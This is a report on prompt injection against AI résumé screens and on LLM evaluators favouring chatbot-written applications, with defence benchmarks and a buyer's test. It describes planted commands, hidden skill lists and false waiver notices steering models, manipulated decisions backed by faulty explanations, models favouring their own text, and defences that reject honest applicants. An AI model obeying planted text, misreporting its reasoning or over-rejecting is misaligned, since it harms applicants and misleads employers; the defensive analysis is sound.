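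### What two defences cost honest applicants

Mu and colleagues also tested two defences. The first was an added instruction telling the model to label anyone who tried to cheat the system as not a match. The second was extra training on 10,000 ordinary requests that each came with a text to work on. The researchers inserted an unrelated instruction into each text and trained the model to point it out instead of obeying it. None of the training examples were résumés, so this defence would work only if the skill carried over to them.

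| Defence | Attack success rate | Candidates accepted when nobody cheats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Added instruction | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| Extra training | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

Using both defences together cut the attacks' success rate by more than half. It also made the screen reject about two in five of the honest candidates it would otherwise have accepted.

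That is a poor trade-off when few applicants cheat. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 hide text. At the rates in the table, the two defences would prevent about 26 raised labels, or about 10 if all the hidden texts were keyword lists, but they would also take a favourable label from about 1,900 honest applicants.

Some of those extra rejections may have been correct. They count as false in the study because the undefended model had accepted the candidates, but that model was more than twice as generous as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The three human judges agreed on 25 pairs and rejected 19 of them. But a model that has become stricter with everyone may also produce fewer raised labels, so part of the measured protection may not come from recognising planted text.

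The added instruction could affect honest candidates quite differently on another model. Mu and colleagues do not name the model in these tests, but its 46.2% acceptance rate matches the one they report for Qwen3 8B, a small open model, without reasoning. On Qwen3 8B, the instruction barely changed how often false notices succeeded, from 80.9% to 80.7%. On GPT-4o Mini, it lowered the average success rate from 39% to 12%, but Mu and colleagues do not report how many honest candidates that model then turned away. A buyer would need both that number and the success rate.

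### Ten candidates in a ranking

Unlike a label for one candidate, a shortlist depends on how candidates compare. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* tests shortlisting by DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, using an advertisement for an IT support specialist and pools of ten invented résumés. The researchers shuffled the résumés in every round, set the temperature to 0.2 and ran 100 rounds for each test with a single planted text.

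Each altered résumé contained one planted sentence, either general praise of the candidate or a command to rank the candidate above everyone else. Neither sentence added a qualification. The model received the résumés as raw text, so the test did not depend on any method of hiding the sentence.

The study measures the effect by rank gain and success rate. Rank gain is the résumé's place in the ranking without the planted text minus its place with it, so a move from eighth to third is a gain of five. The success rate is the share of rounds in which the résumé rises at least one place.

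A success rate that counts any rise in rank can look high even when the planted text has no effect. If a model ranks ten résumés at random, once without the text and once with it, a given résumé has 100 equally likely pairs of places. Its place is the same in 10 of them, higher in 45 and lower in 45, so the text would have a success rate of 45%. The average rank gain would be zero because the rises and falls cancel out, which makes it the safer measure.

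In the first tests, all ten candidates had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In the other tests, half the candidates had ten years and half had five.

| Who used the text | Text | DeepSeek-V3.2: average gain | DeepSeek-V3.2: success rate | GPT-4o-mini: average gain | GPT-4o-mini: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | Praise | 4.2 places | 86% | 0.6 places | 7% |
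| One of ten equals | Command | 4.1 places | 85% | 2.4 places | 60% |
| A stronger candidate | Praise | 1.5 places | 59% | 0.1 places | 14% |
| A stronger candidate | Command | 2.0 places | 79% | 1.0 places | 49% |
| A weaker candidate | Praise | 3.0 places | 41% | 0.0 places | 7% |
| A weaker candidate | Command | 6.5 places | 93% | 2.6 places | 46% |

Among equals, DeepSeek-V3.2's results are close to the highest possible. The average place in a pool of ten is 5.5, so the average gain can't exceed 4.5 places. A résumé that is already first can't rise, so the success rate can't exceed 90%. The model's average gains of more than four places mean that either sentence usually moved the candidate to first place or very near it.

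GPT-4o-mini largely ignored praise but often followed the command. The two figures for its response to praise when candidates were equally qualified are hard to reconcile, and one may be a mistake. If the praised candidate rose in only 7.4% of rounds, an average gain of 0.638 places would require nearly every rise to be from last place to first.

The study's summary describes planted text as less effective on average when candidates differ in quality, and as "occasionally" lifting weaker candidates over stronger ones. This understates the command's effect on DeepSeek-V3.2. Stronger candidates gained only two places because they had little room to rise. If they fill the top five places, their average rank is third, so they can gain at most two places. Weaker candidates can average no lower than eighth, so a gain of 6.5 places took them to an average of 1.5 or better. The command therefore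 regularly put someone with the minimum experience ahead of people with twice as much. "Occasionally" fits GPT-4o-mini and the sentence of praise better.

### When most applicants do it

The researchers then planted the same sentence in more and more of the ten résumés, running 30 rounds for each test. Among equal candidates, DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate fell steadily and approached zero once about eight of the ten carried the text. GPT-4o-mini showed the same decline with the command. In mixed pools, the advantage shrank similarly as more candidates from the same group carried the text.

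In a ranking, every résumé that rises pushes others down, so if all ten carry the hidden text, their average gain in rank must be zero.

The collapse also makes it very unlikely that the 86% success rate for a single planted text is noise. When every résumé contains the same sentence, no candidate has an advantage, so any remaining rises must come from chance or from the changed wording. If DeepSeek-V3.2 had been ranking at random, the success rate would have stayed near 45%. It fell almost to zero, so two runs of the same pool must have produced similar rankings. Two clean runs of each pool would have been a better, more direct check.

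Crowding is unlikely to protect employers at present. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, about one in ten pools of ten applicants has exactly one such résumé, and fewer than 1 in 200 have two or more. Hidden commands are even rarer. Almost every applicant who plants text is therefore competing against people who haven't, which is when the trick works best. When one such résumé rises four places, four others, usually from honest applicants, each drop by one.

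### Newer models and real hiring

Roy and colleagues published the most recent test in November 2026, covering four open models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They wrote résumés for 14 jobs in India and planted three kinds of text in them. One falsely stated that a manager had already chosen the candidate, another claimed an authorised exception, and a third was meant to lower the standard of proof for required skills.

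Three of the four models often followed the hidden instructions when the résumé had no protection. Telling the model that the résumé was untrusted, and marking it off from the instructions, could reduce compliance from about 96% to below 6%. The effect varied by model. GPT-OSS-120B never complied once it was given a warning, while Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying even when the researchers put a marker between all the words of the résumé. Newer models are evidently not safe by default, and the wording of the vendor's request can matter as much as the choice of model.

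Roy and colleagues also checked the reasons the models gave for their decisions. They made 2,191 comparisons in which the model's original decision went against what the attacker wanted, including some where the attacker was an employee without the right permissions. The decision flipped in 93 of these comparisons, and in all 93 the stated reasons contained a new fault. In one example, the model marked a requirement as met that it had earlier marked as unmet. A recruiter who reads only the model's explanation could therefore think a manipulated decision was well supported. To catch the fault, the recruiter would have to compare the explanation with the résumé.

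None of these tests put an application through a working hiring product, with its parser and keyword search. No recruiter looked at the shortlist, and nobody was invited to an interview. The two larger studies used models from 2024 and 2025, many of them small or cheap, and neither included the strongest models of late 2026. Indeed's researchers have tried commands taken from real résumés, but they also measured the labels a model assigned rather than who got an interview.

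A field experiment could test whether hidden text changes hiring decisions. Economists have long measured discrimination by sending employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name, then counting the replies. The same design would work for hidden text, but no such study appears to have been published. One obstacle is the risk of harming real applicants, which is why Zhang and colleagues avoided live screening systems.

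An employer can run a safer version of this test on its own past applications. It can take résumés with hidden text from jobs it has already filled and put each one through its screen as submitted, with the hidden text removed, and with harmless text in its place. It then counts the candidates who cross the shortlist cutoff only in the submitted version. If none of 100 do, the true rate for that screen and that kind of text is probably below 3%.

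## Checking whether a screen favours résumés written by a chatbot

An applicant can also influence an AI screen without hidden text or false claims, by having a chatbot write or polish the résumé. The concern is self-preference, a language model's tendency to choose its own text over text by a person or another model. Even a small preference could change more shortlists than hidden text does, because far more applicants use chatbots. Only about 1% of résumés contain hidden text. By comparison, applicants on the job site Freelancer.com used its AI cover-letter tool for 16.8% of their letters after the site added it in April 2023 (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025, *Signaling in the Age of AI*).

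### A model's summary against a person's

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested nine models on 2,245 résumés that people had written for the site LiveCareer before chatbots were common. They removed the opening summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. Each model then wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words from the rest of the résumé, compared it with the person's, and picked the stronger candidate. When choosing, the model saw only the two summaries, in random order, and no job advertisement.

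Eight of the nine models picked their own version more often, by 26 to 98 percentage points. A model's summary might be better written, so the researchers adjusted for length, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. They also paid 18 people to judge samples of the pairs. The three models in that check usually chose their own summary even where people preferred the human-written one.

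After the adjustment, the gap was between 67 and 82 points for six of the models. A gap of 82 points means that a model picks its own version about 91% of the time and the person's 9%. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly describes the gaps as the share of the time that models favour their own résumés. The table converts the study's adjusted results into the actual shares, where 50% means no preference.

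| Model | Picks its own new summary | Picks its own polished version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 74% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 83% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 63% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 56% | 52% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 49% | 47% |

The last column comes from a second test, in which each model reworded the person's own summary under instructions to add and remove nothing. This is closer to what many applicants do. It is also fairer, because choosing a more informative summary isn't bias, and the new summaries in the first test drew on the whole résumé and could include facts the person had left out. In one of the paper's examples, the person wrote about a friendly attitude and solving network problems, while several models' summaries included a degree and a second language. When the models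 only reworded the summaries, the preference shrank a good deal for GPT-4o and Qwen but hardly at all for GPT-4-turbo.

### Its own style or any chatbot's

According to the study's abstract, models also prefer their own résumés to those of other models. Of the three models tested, the adjusted results support this only for DeepSeek-V3, which favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points and over LLaMA's by 15.5. GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own by about 18 points, and LLaMA showed no clear preference. An applicant can therefore probably get most of the advantage from any capable chatbot, whether or not it matches the employer's.

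Xu and colleagues suspect that models recognise their own writing, because earlier research linked that ability to self-preference. Pagan and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that models favour the same qualities in a text whichever model wrote it. They studied cover letters written by 11 models and scored by nine of them. The scoring models tended to agree on which writer's letters were best, and gave higher scores for the same qualities, above all closeness to the job advertisement. Measured features of the text explained the scores almost exactly as well as knowing which model had written the letter. A model could still use those features to recognise its own style, so the two explanations may overlap. Chen and Xiao tested small open models and found that AI-polished prose was among the changes that most disrupted their comparisons of candidates.

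### How much of this reaches the shortlist

Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations, with 30 runs for each. In each run, a model chose four of ten summaries, which included a human-written version and one written by the model for each of five candidates. Applicants who used the model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The effect was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

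The upper figure, 60%, is ambiguous. If it is a relative increase, the model's versions took about 2.5 of the four places. If it is a gap in percentage points, which is how the paper uses "more likely" elsewhere, they took more than three. Either way, the simulation probably overstates the effect in a real screen, because each pair of résumés described the same person and the model had little but wording to choose by.

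Pagan and colleagues tested conditions closer to a real screen. For each of ten job advertisements, they used 50 CVs and had every writing model produce a cover letter for every candidate. The scoring models rated the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together on a scale of 1 to 10, four times each. When the letter was rated alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters scored highest, at 0.45 points above the average for the same candidates. When the scoring models also saw the CV, the largest advantage for any writing model was 0.12 points. Some preference for a model's own letters remained, ranging from none for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

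The researchers also checked whether a letter could lift a weaker candidate over a stronger one. They ranked the 50 candidates by CV alone, added letters from one model for the top 25 and from another for the bottom 25, and scored everyone again. In the worst combination, the strong candidates had letters from Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and the weaker ones had letters from DeepSeek V3.2. This pairing pushed an average of 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates out of the top 25, and the figure reached 3.2 with some combinations of writers and a single scoring model. But about two of the 25 dropped out even when the same model wrote everyone's letters, so random variation and the content of the letters mattered about as much as the worst choice of chatbot.

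This study included no human-written letters, so it couldn't measure how much an applicant loses by not using a chatbot. That loss is probably larger than from using a weak chatbot, but neither study measured it with complete applications.

The results also depend on which documents the screen reads. Of the models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash treated the different writers least evenly when given only letters, and most evenly when given the CV too. With the CV included, DeepSeek V3.2 became the least even. A buyer therefore can't use a model's results with one set of documents to predict its results with another.

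### What employers learn from a letter anyone can produce

Chatbot-written applications also affect employers who read every application themselves. A tailored letter used to take time to write, so it suggested that the applicant had studied the job and wanted it. When a chatbot can tailor a letter in seconds, the letter is weaker evidence of that effort and interest.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how much a tailored written proposal helped applicants on Freelancer.com before and after ChatGPT's release. They used 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. A language model graded the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they dealt with the particular job. They estimate that before the release, each extra point helped an applicant as much as cutting the asking price by about $9, compared with only about $3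 by spring 2024. By then, the grade also no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job successfully.

Employers also received more applications. The average job drew 29 before ChatGPT's release and 63 after it. Cui and colleagues cite a similar trend at LinkedIn, which reported 45% more applications in 2025 than a year earlier. These figures don't show how much of the rise chatbots caused.

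Cui and colleagues had a cleaner test when Freelancer.com launched its own writing tool, because only some paying members could use it. They compared members with and without access, using data on 5.8 million applications from 2023. The tool made letters more tailored, and the people who had tailored least before gained most. In the market as a whole, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%, and the link between a worker's reputation score on the site and a reply rose by 22%. That shift could hurt newcomers, who have no reputation yet. Neither the number of hires nor wages changed measurably in the months after the launch.

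To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert simulated the pre-ChatGPT market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures describe an extreme case in an economic model, not an observed change. Employers ended up about as well off as before because they also paid lower wages, and workers bore most of the loss.

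*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which 343 people wrote pitches for a job or a start-up. Each person wrote both in a field they had worked in and in one they had not, so the researchers knew which pitches came from experts. Everyone wrote first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert, knowing whether the writer could use ChatGPT. The paper reports that ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4% to 9%.

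The evidence for that range is weaker than it sounds. Error was the squared difference between the estimated probability and the truth, and its average rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance. Confidence changed more clearly. With ChatGPT in use, the share of estimates that were confident and right fell from 22% to 19%, and the share that were confident and wrong fell from 17% to 16%. The evaluators were also poor judges to begin with, since answering "50%" every time would have given a lower average error of 0.25. They seemed to notice that the pitches had become less informative, because they offered about $2 more per candidate for a background check.

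### Whether it counts as manipulation

One view is that a chatbot helps an applicant in the same way as a careers adviser or a friend with good grammar. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which software that improved job seekers' writing got more of them hired, and employers were no less satisfied. Cowgill and colleagues found that ChatGPT reduced evaluators' errors in judging writers from non-English-speaking countries, apparently because it helped real experts more than non-experts. The result was clear on only one of their two measures of accuracy.

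The opposing view is that an applicant's chances should not depend on which program the employer uses. Xu and colleagues warn that the style of the dominant model could become a requirement for getting an interview. Pagan and colleagues add that people who can't pay for a good model lose out, and that rejected candidates have no way of knowing why. Their point about cost is weaker than the one about secrecy, because they use small models running on a laptop to represent applicants without a subscription, but such applicants can also use the free versions of commercial chatbots.

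Much of the disagreement is about who is at fault. An applicant who uses a chatbot to reword a résumé without changing the facts has told the employer nothing false and, unlike someone who hides text, has concealed nothing from the recruiter. A screen that scores the same facts differently when they are reworded is making an error, and the employer is the one who can correct it. An employer has better grounds to object when the job involves writing or when the chatbot adds skills the applicant lacks. A general ban would be hard to enforce because tools for detecting AI-written text are unreliable, as Cui and colleagues note.

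### Testing a screen with paired résumés

An employer can look for this error by giving its screen the same candidates in different wording:

1. Collect résumés for closed jobs from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so that people almost certainly wrote them.
2. Have several chatbots polish each résumé without changing any facts, and check that they added nothing. Include one from the same family as the screen's model.
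3. Have a human editor improve the same résumés. If the screen likes the editor's versions just as much, it is rewarding clear writing and not chatbot style.
4. Run each version through the complete screen several times, with the job advertisement and the usual competing applicants. Enter only one version of a candidate at a time, because a direct comparison between two versions exaggerates the effect.
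5. Count the candidates who make the shortlist in one version but not in the other.

In an invented example, the employer tests 200 candidates, and 170 get the same result with both versions of their résumé. Another 22 make the shortlist only with the polished version, and eight only with the original. If wording made no difference, these 30 should split about evenly, and a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Polishing adds a net 14 candidates to the shortlist, or 7% of the 200. If only ten results had changed, at least nine would have to favour the same version for the evidence to be as convincing.

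Xu and colleagues tried two remedies that an employer could test on the same pairs. In the first, they instructed the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé and to judge only the content. In the second, they took a majority vote among the main model and two very small models that had shown almost no self-preference.

| Model | Gap before | Gap with instruction | Gap with vote |
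|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 points | 61 points | 30 points |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79 points | 30 points | 23 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 points | 60 points | 29 points |

The vote looks better, but it may narrow the gap simply by making the choices more random. The two small models chose between human summaries and their own almost at random. If each voted by coin flip, together they would overrule the main model a quarter of the time, including when it had picked the better candidate. The study reports how far the gap fell but not whether the panel could still tell strong candidates from weak ones. An employer that tries either remedy should therefore add some pairs in which one candidate is plainly better qualified, and check that the screen still chooses that candidate.

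## Hardening a résumé screen

The builder of a résumé screen chooses which text reaches the model, how the software marks that text as untrusted, what instructions the model gets about the text, which model reads it, what form the answer takes and where a person checks the result. All of these choices can help against hidden commands. Hidden lists of skills are far more common, and only the choice of which text reaches the model does much against them. A visible false claim will usually get past everything except a person who checks it.

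### Which text reaches the model

Hidden text has no effect if the software passes on only what a person would see on the page. The builder can compare the extracted text with an image of the page, as one of the detectors from Zhang and colleagues does, and drop any text missing from the image. This removes any hidden text, whether it is a list of skills or a command. It is also fair to applicants who didn't know their template contained hidden text, because the screen scores their visible page like anyone else's.

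ResumeShield, an open-source tool by Barach, cleans résumés in web-page format. It keeps only the text that a browser would display, deletes invisible characters, and changes look-alike letters from other alphabets back to ordinary ones. This takes less than a millisecond for a short document. The first version doesn't handle PDF or Word files, which offer other ways to hide text.

Deleting suspicious phrases is much less reliable. ResumeShield does this too, but in Barach's test with a simulated model, 16.7% of the planted commands still changed the result with all its filters on. Those commands used wording that the filter didn't cover.

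The four commands that ResumeShield's detector missed entirely were in visible text. Barach sees this as a dilemma for the applicant, since software can detect a hidden command and a recruiter can see a visible one. An applicant who lies about a skill avoids this dilemma, because a false claim in ordinary type looks the same as a true one.

### Marking off the résumé and warning the model

Some planted text will still reach the model, so the builder should also make clear which part of the input is the résumé. The software can put the résumé in the system message with the developer's instructions, in the user message, or in a tool message, which is meant for material the software has fetched. It can also add tags that label the résumé as untrusted.

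Akdemir and Levy (2025), in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, compared these options at Indeed. Their screen gives a model a job description, a résumé and about ten criteria set by the employer. The model rates each criterion from 0 to 4, where 0 means the résumé contains no evidence for it. The researchers collected commands that real applicants had hidden, used Google's Gemini 2.5 to write ten new texts inspired by them, and edited the results.

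They then tested every combination of the ten texts, five OpenAI models, twelve prompt designs and two answer formats, which made 1,200 experiments. Each experiment used the same 50 job-applicant pairs, with 485 criteria in all. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the planted text caused a statistically significant drop in the share of "no evidence" labels, compared with the same résumés without it. By that measure, 317 of the 1,200 attacks (26%) succeeded.

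The table shows the success rates for six designs that put the résumé in a tool message. Each figure covers 50 experiments, one for each pairing of a model and a planted text. In the last column, the model also had to report whether the résumé contained an attempt at manipulation.

| How the software presents the résumé | Labels only | Labels and a report of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| No tags and no warning | 54% | 34% |
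| Tags only | 48% | 30% |
| Tags, and a warning about tool messages | 40% | 24% |
| Tags, and a warning about tool messages and tagged text | 30% | 14% |
| Tags, and a warning that this applicant is attempting manipulation | 22% | 12% |
| The same warning, placed directly before and after the résumé | 12% | 12% |

Tags alone did little. Most of the improvement came from giving the model increasingly specific instructions about what to do with the tagged text. The best design used the last row's tags and warnings but put the résumé in a user message, and only 4% of attacks on it succeeded.

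The most effective warning accuses every applicant of cheating, which is false for nearly all of them. Akdemir and Levy included it only to see how well a screen could do if an earlier step had already detected the attack. To their surprise, they found no drawback to using it every time, except that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer. But they did not check whether the accusation made the labels less accurate.

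A defence that works well on one model may not on another. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German security institute CISPA, tested several defences on a range of tasks. On the small open model Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded 30% of the time without a defence, 24% with a written warning, and 20% with a special character between all the words of the outside text. On GPT-4o-mini, the warning worked better than the special character, lowering the rate from 19% to 6% rather than to 10%.

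Converting the outside text into a code almost eliminated successful attacks on Llama, but the model often couldn't decode the text and gave meaningless answers. The researchers also tested InjecGuard, a separate program that filters text before the model reads it. It stopped nearly all attacks in most of the 21 styles tested, but let through more than 70% in four of them.

Tags and warnings can't be expected to stop data injection, because the model takes a false list of skills as evidence, not as an instruction. The experiments at Indeed don't measure this risk, because all ten planted texts pushed the model to give high ratings and none was a plain list of skills.

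### Which model reads it

The share of attacks that succeeded differed greatly among the five models in the Indeed experiments. The table shows this share for each model, first across all 24 combinations of prompt design and answer format, then for the worst and best combinations.

| Model | All combinations | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 10% | 0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9.6% | 40% | 0% |
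| o3-mini | 20.8% | 60% | 0% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 48.7% | 90% | 20% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52.1% | 100% | 0% |

Akdemir and Levy conclude that a cheap model with a good prompt can be as safe as a better model. With gpt-4.1-mini, all ten planted texts succeeded under the worst design, and the success rate fell to zero with better defenses. Akdemir and Levy give the initial rate as 52.1%, which understates the change because it is an average that includes the well-defended designs.

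Models that reason before answering can still be steered by planted text. Both o4-mini and o3-mini reason first, but o3-mini followed planted text about twice as often as gpt-4.1, which doesn't reason first.

A builder who runs an open model can also retrain it to ignore commands in outside text. Cui, Wu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on Llama 3 8B. StruQ lowered the commands' success rate from 30% to 0.5%, and SecAlign lowered it to 8%.

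### How far to trust a result of 0%

A single design reduced the success rate of planted text to 0% for four of Indeed's five models. That is good evidence for the design, but it doesn't prove that those models are immune.

One reason is that 0% means no *significant* fall in "no evidence" labels. In Indeed's full dataset, about a third of the labels were "no evidence". If the same was true of the 485 labels in each experiment, a planted text had to remove at least 24 "no evidence" labels, or about one for every two résumés, to count as a success. The real threshold was higher because the researchers also corrected for the number of comparisons. But removing a single label could be enough for an applicant who lacks one required certificate.

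Ten texts are also a small sample of what applicants might write. Even if none of the ten succeeds, the share of similar texts that would succeed could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Akdemir and Levy chose the best design after seeing the results and did not confirm it on new résumés or new texts. All the texts were in English and appeared in the same place in every résumé. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *PIArena*, a comparison of defences, that defences that did well against a fixed set of texts did not always do well against attackers who adapt.

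Whether these designs hurt honest applicants is also unknown. The researchers compared each design only with its own results on clean résumés, so they would have missed a warning that made the model harsher with everyone. Such an effect is plausible, because in tests by Mu and colleagues, an added instruction made a résumé screen accept about a quarter fewer candidates when nobody cheated.

Defences can also make a model discard legitimate text. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (University of Illinois, 2026) describes a test in which every planted instruction contains information that the task requires. For example, a model has to list the universities mentioned in a document, and a planted question names one more. The model should add that university to its list without answering the question. If it answers, it has followed the planted text, and if it leaves the university out,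 it has ignored information it needed.

None of the 48 combinations of models and defences scored high on both resisting the instructions and using the information in them. With SecAlign, two Llama models resisted 99.3% of the instructions, but one used the information only 71% of the time, down from 97% without SecAlign, and the other 74%, down from 92%. In one experiment, further training on examples like those in the test recovered much of the loss.

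The tasks were translation, editing, extraction and counting, so the size of the loss in hiring is unknown. But honest résumés can contain sentences that look like instructions, such as a safety rule a nurse wrote for her ward. A screen that drops such a line loses evidence of her work.

### What developers report about newer models

The models in the Indeed experiments date from 2025, and developers now publish injection results for newer models. Most of these results come from tests of agents, which are models that browse, write code or use other software on their own.

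How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 found that attacks never succeeded in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without those safeguards and 57.1% with them. A system that screens thousands of résumés also faces repeated attempts, so a buyer should ask for the success rate over many attempts as well as for one.

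Safeguards outside the model can matter more than the model itself. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 working in a browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without these safeguards and 0.5% with them. An employer who builds a screen directly on a model may not get the safeguards included in the developer's own browser product.

OpenAI tested its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, with instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files and other material. Between 2.9% and 3.8% of these attacks succeeded, according to August 2026 figures reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. When the attack came from the user, only about 0.05% succeeded against Sol. Instructions planted in a résumé are the first kind of attack, so a buyer should check which kind a vendor's figure describes.

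Newer models may resist planted text better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but jailbreaks are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, a different problem from planted text in a résumé.

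These figures cannot be converted into a rate for a résumé screen. An attacker usually wants an agent to do something unrelated to its task, such as sending private data to a stranger, so the model may detect the conflict. An applicant who plants text wants the screen to do its normal task of rating the candidate, but to give a higher rating. Geng and colleagues found that defences have fundamental difficulty when the planted task matches the real one in this way.

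### What form the answer must take

A builder can limit the model's output to a score or a fixed set of labels. Planted text then can't make the model write anything else, but it can still make the model choose a label that is too high. Indeed's software accepted only valid labels, yet the worst design for gpt-4.1-mini failed against all ten texts.

Asking the model to report suspected manipulation along with its labels lowered the success rate of attacks from 30% to 22.5% across all models and designs. Akdemir and Levy don't say how often these reports were correct, so a builder shouldn't use them to reject anyone.

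The CISPA study appears to favour narrow tasks with fixed answers. Its summary refers to 37 real-world applications, but 30 were published instructions from custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform and the other seven were standard laboratory tasks. The researchers ran the instructions on their own models and did not attack live products.

Attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 32% of the time with the real chatbots' instructions and 12% with the laboratory tasks. For GPT-5-mini, the rates were 28% and 7%. The researchers say this is because many real chatbots accept almost any request, so a planted one doesn't look out of place. A chatbot that played a virtual girlfriend followed 63% of the planted instructions, while a spam detector that could answer only "spam" or "not spam" followed 6%.

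A résumé screen looks more like the spam detector, but the 6% should give its builder little reassurance. The planted instructions were to do unrelated work, such as analyzing electric car sales, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer dealt with that request. Text that only changed "spam" to "not spam" would not have counted, though a dishonest applicant wants the equivalent change in a résumé screen.

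A reviewer can also notice more when the model gives a score than when it answers only yes or no. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a résumé for each of 14 jobs. Scores out of 100 fell for 13 or 14 of the jobs, depending on the model. With yes-or-no answers, the share of yes answers fell for between two and 12 jobs.

The score cutoff that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models, so a vendor that switches models without resetting the cutoff may change who gets through.

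Having the model judge each requirement separately gives the reviewer the most to check, but the judgments can be wrong. When the evidence for required qualifications was removed, the four models detected that it was missing between 26% and 87% of the time. A builder could therefore require the model to copy the résumé line that supports each judgment, and use ordinary code to confirm that the line appears on the visible page. This would catch a high label that has no supporting text, but not one based on a false claim in the résumé.

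### Where a person checks

A person should read a random sample of the rejected applications as well as the shortlist. The shortlist will include many of the résumés that planted text has moved up, but not the honest applicants who lost their places to them or those whom an overcautious defence rejected.

The reviewer needs to see the original page beside the model's explanation, which can contain errors even when an attack fails to change the decision. Roy and colleagues found that the planted text or improper request had introduced a new fault into the explanation in eight of the 2,098 comparisons where the decision stayed the same.

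To catch false claims in a résumé's visible text, the employer has to check outside the résumé, for instance by confirming a certificate with its issuer or setting a short work test. It can limit these checks to shortlisted candidates and the skills that got them shortlisted.

People should also control any exceptions to the job's requirements. In one experiment by Roy and colleagues, an employee without permission to make exceptions asked models to drop a requirement and shortlist a candidate. The models complied about 65% of the time when the prompt contained only the hiring rule. Compliance fell to about 6% when the prompt also set out what users were allowed to change, and marking off the employee's request lowered it further.

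Roy and colleagues still advise enforcing such permissions in the software rather than the model. If exceptions come only from a setting that authorised staff control, the model never has to distinguish genuine waivers from false ones. That should also make a false waiver notice in a résumé easier to disregard.

### An acceptance test for a buyer

Before signing a contract, a buyer can test a screen on applications for jobs the buyer has already filled. The limits below are rules of thumb, not an industry standard.

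| What to measure | How many cases | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a harmless made-up word in hidden type reaches the model | 300 files in the formats that applicants use | It reaches the model in any file |
| Whether planted text gets an unqualified candidate through | 300 candidates for hidden commands and 300 for hidden skills | Any candidate gets through repeatedly |
| How many honest applicants the defences turn away | 5,000 past applications, with the defences on and off | A net loss of more than about 12 |
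| Whether the screen notices a missing qualification | 100 résumés, with and without one required qualification | The score fails to fall for more than 10 |

For the first check, the vendor has to show the text the model received. If the vendor refuses, the buyer can't verify the step that matters most for hidden skills. If the word doesn't get through in any of 300 files, it probably gets through in fewer than 1% of similar files.

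The second check should use candidates whom the screen always rejects when their résumés contain no planted text, so that a changed result is unlikely to be chance. An independent security tester should write the planted texts and keep them from the vendor. Varying the texts matters as much as the number of candidates, because 300 copies of one text would test only that text. Even if 30 different texts all fail, up to about 10% of similar texts might still work. The texts should cover every language in which the employer recruits.

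The limit of 12 in the third check comes from comparing the harm a defence does with the harm it prevents. If 1% of 5,000 applicants hide text, there are 50 cases. Most are lists of skills, which raised the label for 7% to 23% of candidates in most of the settings that Mu and colleagues tested. Without a defence, the hidden text would change about 4 to 12 results. A defence that makes more than 12 honest applicants fail probably does more harm than good, and one that makes more than 50 fail certainly does at that attempt rate. Because results also vary by chance, the buyer should repeat the runs before rejecting a product over a small difference.

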